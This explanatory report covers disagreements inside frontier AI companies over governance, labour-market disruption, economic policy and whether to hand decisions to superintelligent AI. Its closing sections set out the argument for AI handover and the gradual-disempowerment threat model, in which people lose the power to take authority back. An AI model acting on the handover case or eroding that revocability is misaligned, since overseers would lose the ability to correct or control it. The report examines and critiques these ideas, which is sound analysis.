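# Disagreements within AI companies over preparing society for transformative AI and regulating it

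## Who speaks for an AI company, and what do its people disagree about?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many people who work at these companies expect to see transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. They disagree, both between companies and within them, about what society should prepare for, how fast development should go, which laws governments should pass, and who should check the companies' work.

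### Who sets a company's position

The companies' boards hold formal power. At OpenAI, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, and a committee of the Foundation's own board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees safety practice throughout the organisation. OpenAI settled these terms in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, counted the Foundation's power to halt the release of a model among the concessions that the attorneys general won, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security, as Not For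 Private Gain (2026) stressed.

The overseers may not be very independent of the company. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board were almost identical, and the members largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He sits on the safety committee and is only an observer on the company's board, which separates the two boards somewhat, but one appointment does not remove the overlap.

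Anthropic divides control differently. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Anthropic describes them as insulated from any financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders hold most of the remaining power. They jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust does not pick (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors share the other 49.9%. If the founders do not reach a majority among themselves, their share follows the public vote.

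An AI company's policy staff write its positions on law and present them to governments. At OpenAI they work under Chris Lehane, its top lobbyist. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) described his approach, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules until these amount to a national standard. A second, smaller group works on longer-term questions. Dean Ball joined in July 2026 to lead it. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he announced that his Strategic Futures team would shape policy on subjects such as catastrophic risk and AI's effect on the labour market, and would report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

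Scientists have a different kind of authority, since they can describe what the models do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned publicly about the dangers of the work. Researchers without a title also have leverage, because few people can replace them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, put pay packages for the most elite in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told her that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that what "ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". The two explanations are hard to separate, because researchers see the technology first. Curi's sources also said that executives had come to regard some regulation as politically inevitable and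 wanted to shape it.

### Official positions and personal ones

An official position is one that a company publishes in its own name. OpenAI (2026) published a list of its positions in June 2026. It backed three state laws or bills on frontier AI safety, in California, New York and Illinois, and asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption, once a comprehensive federal framework exists. OpenAI said it expects its priorities to change.

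Employees also speak for themselves, and some say explicitly when they are doing so. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) opened his team's blog on OpenAI's website with a notice that its posts give the authors' views, not the organisation's.

It is harder to separate personal views from company positions when senior leaders are involved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna supported Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI called that support personal and said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher there, welcomed the statement and said that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the group. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI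 isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the statement left out the role of Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, in establishing the super PAC. If he did help set it up, calling the Brockmans' support personal may be accurate about who paid but still mislead readers about whose interests the money served.

The distinction between a company's positions and its employees' views still matters, because researchers cannot commit their company to anything by posting their opinions, and a company's statement is not evidence that its staff agree with it.

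### The four disputes

People disagree mostly about how large the changes to prepare for will be and when they will come. In its official agenda, OpenAI considers public wealth funds, tax changes and benefits that follow workers between jobs, which would make little sense if the company expected only a modest shift in employment. Some people also expect a handover, in which decision-making authority passes from humans to AI systems, and they disagree about whether society should prepare for it or prevent it.

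People at AI companies disagree about pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, with the option to slow or stop. More than 1,000 people, including employees of the leading companies, backed a 2026 petition on the subject.

That prospect is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training better AI systems. Each generation of models could then help to build the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement, and progress might outrun people's ability to check it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using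 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every workday of human labour, though running time does not measure progress. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention in over half of cases, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. People who think recursive self-improvement is close have a stronger reason to want pacing than those who expect scarce computing power and human judgement to hold it back.

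Disagreement about AI laws has shifted from whether to have any to how much companies must disclose, how much oversight they must accept, and whether a federal law should override earlier state laws.

Checks on AI companies start with the safety framework, a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. On 7 August 2026 preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The framework therefore restricted the model it covered,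 but total reinforcement learning hardly slowed. OpenAI also wrote the rules, judged the evidence and published the figures. This is self-assessment, in which a company judges how dangerous its own models are or how good its safeguards are. The alternative is an external audit, and calls for one have grown since insiders such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, began to attack their employers' safety practices in public.

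### OpenAI's earlier splits

These arguments are about as old as OpenAI. Early in 2016 Brockman sat in a San Francisco group house with Dario Amodei, then a Google researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy, and debated whom to tell about what AI might become. Brockman thought AI's makers should inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported the debate in a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished.

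Amodei joined OpenAI that year and eventually ran its research. In 2017 the leadership briefly discussed selling artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and he nearly quit over it. He also fought with Brockman over who would work on the language models, and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research safety and address AI's dangers. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others, and they founded Anthropic.

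Anthropic's founders give safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* noted that Hagey found plenty of evidence for that, but also a good deal of wounded pride. Her sources were current and former employees of the two rival companies, both of which are preparing to go public, so some of them had a reason to favor one side.

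In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was soon back in charge. The directors' reasons are less clear. Fortune (2024) called the board "safety-focused" and recounted that Altman had earlier berated one director, Helen Toner, for implicitly criticising the company in a safety paper she co-wrote. The Decoder mentions internal accusations that he had been manipulative and dishonest, but an internal investigation later cleared him. These accounts don't establish that a dispute over safety policy caused the dismissal. The episode does show that the board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive was not enough to keep him from returning.

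Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike. The two had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2024). In a parting message, Leike urged his former colleagues to "ship" the cultural change he thought the company needed. By August 2026 the head of ethics and the head of safety systems had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), although a departure by itself does not show that the person disagreed with the company.

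### Miles Brundage's resignation

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 and explained his reasons at length in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He had worked there for more than six years and was head of policy research for a time. In his last role, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he advised the executives and the board.

He judged that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for general benefit. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He left open whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time, since that depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He differed with the industry about how urgently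 to act on this lack of readiness, and he thought some of the work belonged outside the industry.

Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to write on every topic he cared about. He thought some of the constraints were reasonable and had helped write them, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. When someone inside a company warns that AI is improving quickly, listeners often dismiss it as hype. He accepted that he would lose some access to information about the newest systems, but thought public information was enough to justify urgency. He had also already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they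 needed to do.

From outside the company, Brundage wanted to argue mainly for regulation. He argued that private and social interests diverge, and that a company cannot easily prove to its rivals that it is being careful, so each assumes the others will cut corners and has a reason to do the same. He granted that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are novel, diffuse, or unlikely but enormous. He also rejected the idea that democracies should simply race autocracies to build AI, because a race makes the corner-cutting worse.

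He left on good terms. He thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on drafts, recommended OpenAI to most people thinking of working there, and had not yet decided whether to accept its offer of funding and early access to models for his next project. A sceptical reader may therefore discount his praise. His admission about readiness is harder to discount, because he had nothing to gain by making it. After he left, OpenAI broke up his team. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, and some projects went to Joshua Achiam, who had left by August 2026.

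### What each kind of evidence can show

Court records are the most reliable source on events inside a company, because witnesses testify under oath and opposing lawyers challenge their answers. But they cover only matters involved in a lawsuit. Filings to financial regulators are nearly as reliable, since the law punishes companies that mislead investors, and this makes the figures on Anthropic's votes unusually solid.

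Other company documents come next. They establish the company's official position, and admissions against its interest deserve weight. Flattering numbers deserve less because outsiders can rarely check them. A signed statement, such as an open letter, proves that particular people endorsed a text, but not why each of them signed or what their colleagues think. Posts under a person's own name give more of the reasoning, and the writer's reputation is at stake. They still give only one person's view, which is sometimes guarded. For example, some former OpenAI employees had signed agreements that restricted criticism of the company.

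Anonymous reports rank last, though they are often the only evidence of a private argument. Those based on documents are more reliable than those based on what people told the reporter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, draws on internal Slack messages, though whoever leaks messages also chooses which ones to leak. When a report relies only on what unnamed people said, readers cannot judge the speakers' motives. One unnamed source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy, while an unnamed White House official called the company an incredible partner.

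Nearly all of this material concerns US companies, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders know little about dissent inside Chinese AI companies. Staff there may be quiet because they agree with their employers, or because they have no safe way to disagree in public.

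## How should society prepare for lost jobs and a changed economy?

### Amodei's forecast and the replies

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the exposed fields. Anthropic's research found that people at the time mostly used AI to help them do their jobs, but Amodei expected companies to switch to having AI do the job itself in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios wrote that employers would probably stop opening new positions first, then stop refilling old ones, and only then replace existing workers. If that is right, hiring should fall well before layoffs rise.

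Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within two weeks (Nolan, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, 2025). Anthropic answered that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth (Thubron, *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*). Huang was blunter in 2026, when he called job-loss predictions "not helpful" and accused fellow chief executives of a "God complex" (Moneywise, *Jensen Huang calls AI doomers' 50% job-loss prediction 'ridiculous'*). In July he called the fear of mass unemployment absurd and said that current data contradicted it (TechCentral.ie, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses due to AI 'absurd'*, 2026).

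Huang does expect AI to change every job. "Many tasks will be automated away," he told a startup event that month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But he thinks a job is more than its tasks, so AI can take over many of them without ending the job. Both men have a business interest in this debate. Nvidia could sell fewer chips if governments taxed or slowed automation, and Amodei's warning is also a claim about how good his product is.

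OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is closer to Huang's view. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, he argues that people may buy more of something when AI makes it cheaper, so workers don't necessarily lose a task just because AI can do it. Sam Altman said in May 2026 that he had been wrong about AI's impact on employment.

Amodei's position has moved back and forth, as Lichtenberg (2026) traced in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people starting with the least skilled. In May he sounded more hopeful and invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. In June he returned to his warning, saying that lasting job loss might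 be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and that governments should respond with measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

Amodei suggested in May that if AI takes over 90% of a job, the other 10% would expand to fill the working day and make each person about ten times as productive. In this hopeful scenario, everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten times as much of the product. If they want three times as much, employers need 30% of the original staff. Demand for software might grow tenfold, but demand for tax returns probably wouldn't. Markets also need time to grow, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

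One of the strongest challenges to Amodei's timetable comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. In a July 2026 essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research, he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not fared worse than other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He argued that this is because AI's abilities are uneven. He noted that there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. McCrory conceded that hiring of young people had softened in jobs exposed to AI, and that recursive self-improvement could make something like Amodei's scenario possible later.

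### What the 2026 labour studies found

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide some of the most detailed US evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do or speed up, and compared employment across age groups.

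They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline finding is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with their employment in the other three groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in those three groups rather than a fall in exposed jobs.

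The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, which fits the early part of the sequence Axios described. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly assists them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Both findings support AI as a cause. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

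McCrory's finding about unemployment and the other result can both be true, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation, so employers can stop hiring beginners without raising any occupation's unemployment rate. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thought AI might explain part of the rise.

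The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring at 28% for office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Part of the fall in hiring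 may reflect people staying in their jobs, which leaves firms with fewer posts to fill.

Canadian researchers found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. A later study by the same agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which AI can't easily explain. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, while workers in those occupations have continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as workers elsewhere. But it also found that the risk of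 unemployment for workers in exposed occupations began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

So far these numbers are a long way from Amodei's forecast. Unemployment was 4.2% just after the early end of his range, and employment among the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell 11% over three and a half years, far less than the loss of half of all entry-level positions that he forecast. But his range runs until 2030, and if the change is sudden, as he expects, the data may not show much before it comes. Huang is right about total employment, but his general reassurance doesn't fit people in their early twenties well. Brookings adds a caution that applies to both men's claims: companies adopted these models so recently that any lasting effect would probably take years to show up in the data.

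Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI in the next few years than US adults do. In "The AI expectations gap" (October 2026), the company reported August surveys of both groups. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mostly over how far and how fast it will progress. Anthropic's staff see the research up close, but they also chose to work there and have a financial stake in its success. Their forecast about discoveries does not show what they expect to happen to jobs, and Amodei and McCrory, who both work at Anthropic, disagree about that.

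### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic first collected other people's ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which described nine kinds of policy, from training grants to taxes on computing power, and said that they did not necessarily represent the company's own positions. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own framework for the United States, with three tiers that depend mainly on the unemployment rate. OpenAI had released its proposals that April and summarised them in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The two companies' main economic measures compare as follows.

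| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capital accounts | Government, perhaps with shares in AI companies | Children, then young adults and workers in exposed jobs, eventually all working-age adults | None: start now |
| Anthropic: wage insurance | Government | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | None: start now |
| Anthropic: longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs | Government | People who lose their jobs or cannot find a first one | Unemployment of about 10% |
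| Anthropic: lasting income support, possibly a basic income or wealth fund | Possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use | A large share of the population | Unemployment above historical peaks |
| OpenAI: public wealth fund | Returns on the fund's investments | Every citizen | None |
| OpenAI: expanding safety nets | Government, with more tax on capital and AI gains | People whom AI disrupts | Disruption above thresholds still to be set |
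| OpenAI: "efficiency dividends" | Employers | Their workers, through pay, benefits or shorter hours | Productivity gains from AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic commit themselves to different degrees. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" but is fairly direct about who should pay. According to The Decoder, its main recommendations include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Anthropic is more precise about when each measure should start but vaguer about its own contribution. In 2025, Amodei called a tax on AI use "a reasonable solution". A year later, the company listed such levies only as candidates for the worst case, and wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for that case.

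Unemployment may stay well below that worst case even if Amodei is right. The US rate reached roughly 25% in 1933 and almost 15% in April 2020. If "historical peaks" includes the Depression, even 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's 10–20% range, would not reach Anthropic's third tier. The chief executive's forecast could then come true without the company owing a new tax.

The unemployment trigger also misses the people identified in the labour studies. A graduate who never gets a first job cannot claim wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have lost a job. Payments for basic needs would cover that graduate, but only once national unemployment reaches about 10%. Until then, Anthropic proposes training grants, better job matching and capital accounts, though it admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to cushion near-term job losses. The framework does advise governments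 to watch wages, participation and underemployment too, but a trigger based on hiring rates for people under 26 would respond sooner.

Anthropic's boldest commitment is to support, at the second tier, rules and incentives that limit how fast firms displace workers. These would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the rest. They would restrict Anthropic's own customers, and they concern how quickly businesses use AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

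For now both companies are mostly paying for research. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced an initial $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000, plus credits for using its models, and chose 14 independent projects in August 2026, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Some critics told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that grand plans for the future distract from rules that would bind the company today.

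### How much a token tax would raise

Amodei told Axios that his tax on AI use would take perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earns each time someone uses its model, and the government would redistribute the money. He called it a "token tax," after the small units of text that models process, and noted that it was against his own economic interest.

Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July 2026 at about $100 billion. Three per cent of that is $3 billion, which would give each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States about $11 a year.

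The money could go further in a narrower programme. One idea on Anthropic's 2025 list, from Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, would support workers displaced by automation at an initial cost of about $700 million a year, and the tax's $3 billion a year would cover that four times over. But unless AI companies' revenue grew enormously, the tax would raise too little in the crisis it is meant for. At 10% unemployment, some 17 million Americans would be out of work, and $3 billion would give each of them about $175 a year. Axios suggested that the tax could eventually raise trillions. To raise even $1 trillion in a year at 3%, AI companies would need revenue of $33 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy.

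Public ownership would raise more, because share prices reflect expected future profits as well as this year's sales. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the big AI companies. His office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay everyone more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The estimate depends on current valuations, and the fund might have to sell shares to pay that much.

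*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the general idea. This is fair to OpenAI, which proposed a public wealth fund. Its chief executive also suggested giving the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. But Sanders overstates Anthropic's support. He quotes a heading from the 2025 list, which the company had said did not necessarily represent its views, and in 2026 Anthropic still named such funds only as a possibility for its third tier.

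### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

AI companies hold much of the best data on how people use AI at work, so governments preparing for lost jobs depend partly on what the companies choose to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing, according to unnamed people who spoke to Wired. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relayed their account. They said that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", and that at least one other member of the team also left. Some of them said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Cunningham now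 works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* page.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". That is a much better reason to act on job losses than to publish less about them. OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said its economic work had expanded since Chatterji arrived and covered disruptions as well as benefits.

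OpenAI later addressed the subject in an April 2026 report that considered what AI can do, where people remain essential, how demand responds to lower prices and how people use ChatGPT. According to Morningstar, the report classed 18% of US jobs as at relatively higher risk in the near term, but judged that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear. Eighteen per cent of US jobs is close to 30 million. The report shows that OpenAI does not avoid the topic, but it can't settle the complaint that the company favours reassuring results, because outsiders don't see the drafts it decides not to release.

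To its credit, Anthropic let McCrory contradict its chief executive in public, although "no significant effect so far" is a convenient finding for a company that sells AI to employers. Giving outsiders data that they can use against the company is a harder test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's published records of Claude use to separate automation from assistance, and found that the falls in young people's employment were in jobs where automation dominates. OpenAI could answer Cunningham's complaint by releasing comparable data on ChatGPT and letting outside economists decide what to report.

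## Should people hand decisions to AI systems more capable than themselves?

An AI system that takes over a job also takes over the decisions that went with it. In November 2026 people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about how much decision-making AI should take over. Many of them expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, and they disagreed about whether society should ever give such a system authority.

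### What Axios reported and how Anthropic replied

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether "some employees" means a small circle or whole departments.

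The article also described "top AI executives" pushing back against this view. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) took that phrase to largely signal a talking point that often comes from OpenAI. This is his inference, but Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its competitors had an obvious reason to make its chief executive look strange.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Dario Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The training is meant to stop Claude from taking authority without permission, which is a separate issue from whether people should give it authority.

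Amodei himself replied later that day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also said that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. Axios stood by its report.

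Amodei denied a stronger claim than the article's main one. The headline was about free will, but Axios attributed to Anthropic's staff the view that people should surrender "some decision-making power". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his own previous remarks on the subject.

### Four things people might hand over

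People in this dispute conflate several transfers of power, which a hospital can illustrate. Its doctors might let an AI system complete a task, such as planning one patient's radiotherapy, and check the plan before using it. They might let it decide a class of cases, such as every emergency patient's place in the queue, without anyone reviewing each choice. The hospital's owners might give it authority over the institution, including the budget, the hiring and the rules for the queue. They might even give up the power to take that authority back, by signing it away or by laying off everyone who knew how to run the hospital.

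Someone can want AI to plan radiotherapy and still refuse to let it run the hospital. A quotation in favour of delegation therefore means little unless we know what the speaker wanted to delegate, and what Amodei wanted to delegate varies a good deal between his remarks.

In his November reply, he wrote that more independence for AI in work such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He treats all three as tasks. Doctors can test a new drug and programmers can review software, but driving is already a class of decisions, because nobody approves a driverless car's turns one by one.

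Amodei had gone further in February 2026, recommending that people hand over whole classes of decisions. He told the *New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Other remarks that Axios collected look milder in context. In November 2024 Amodei said that AI systems would become "the PIs", the principal investigators who run laboratories, and would order people around. He was forecasting how research might work, not proposing how society should be governed. He told CBS in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. At the time Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use Claude for such weapons, because it considered current systems too unreliable.

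Dario Amodei came closest to suggesting that people hand over an institution to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about what powerful AI could do for the world. He imagined AI systems distributing resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", but he was listing possible economies for a time when human labour has lost most of its market value. In the same passage, he mentioned a large universal basic income and the chance that people will stay economically valuable after all, and he warned that every option had many possible problems.

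Axios also cited a slide that surfaced during litigation and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety framework and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. The slide is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

Two writers who examined Amodei's record disagree about his denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and relies even more on what other Anthropic leaders have said. Mowshowitz seems closer to the truth about Amodei himself, since none of the remarks above endorses giving up the power to take authority back, though they do show that he is willing to delegate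 much more than single tasks.

### The argument for handover

As Axios described it, the case for handover is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. The argument depends on three premises: that AI is measurably better at some life-critical decisions, that more people die if it isn't allowed to make them, and that people can limit the authority they give it and later revoke it. Without the last premise, it would be reckless to make a permanent commitment based on a few good results.

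A record of past performance is an incomplete measure because it covers only the situations that came up and the outcomes that somebody chose to count. An AI system could beat doctors on average and still fail terribly in a rare emergency that the record doesn't contain. Supporters can answer that human doctors also fail in rare emergencies, and that regulators already approve medicines based on trials and then watch for side effects. That is a good answer for decisions made thousands of times, but it doesn't help with a decision such as whether to go to war, because there is no long series of similar cases in which to compare the AI's choices with people's.

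A hospital that refuses to let an AI make decisions can still have it advise a doctor, which might save most of the lives that handing over the decisions would save. Supporters of handing them over reply that a human decision-maker is sometimes too slow, or overrules good advice. They are clearly right about emergency braking, where nobody has time to review anything, but their case is weaker wherever a person could take ten minutes to think.

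Amodei's own objection is that AI government would lack legitimacy. A prison sentence or a tax is binding partly because the people who set it answer to the public, and better calculation would not make an AI accountable in that way. A supporter of handover could reply that voters might choose AI government democratically. But if they could never reverse the choice, they would also bind later generations, who had no vote.

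The argument for handing over decisions depends heavily on people being able to take that authority back, and this is its weakest premise. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the open ways people steer society, such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken a less visible protection, which is that governments and markets have so far needed people in order to function.

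Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, explained how this might happen to a state. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police to apply force, officials to carry out policy, and workers to pay taxes, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate. Ball argued that if autonomous systems supply the force and data centres supply the revenue, rulers may no longer need a bargain with the public, and people can start to lose power even while they continue to vote. Nobody could then enforce a legal right to take authority back.

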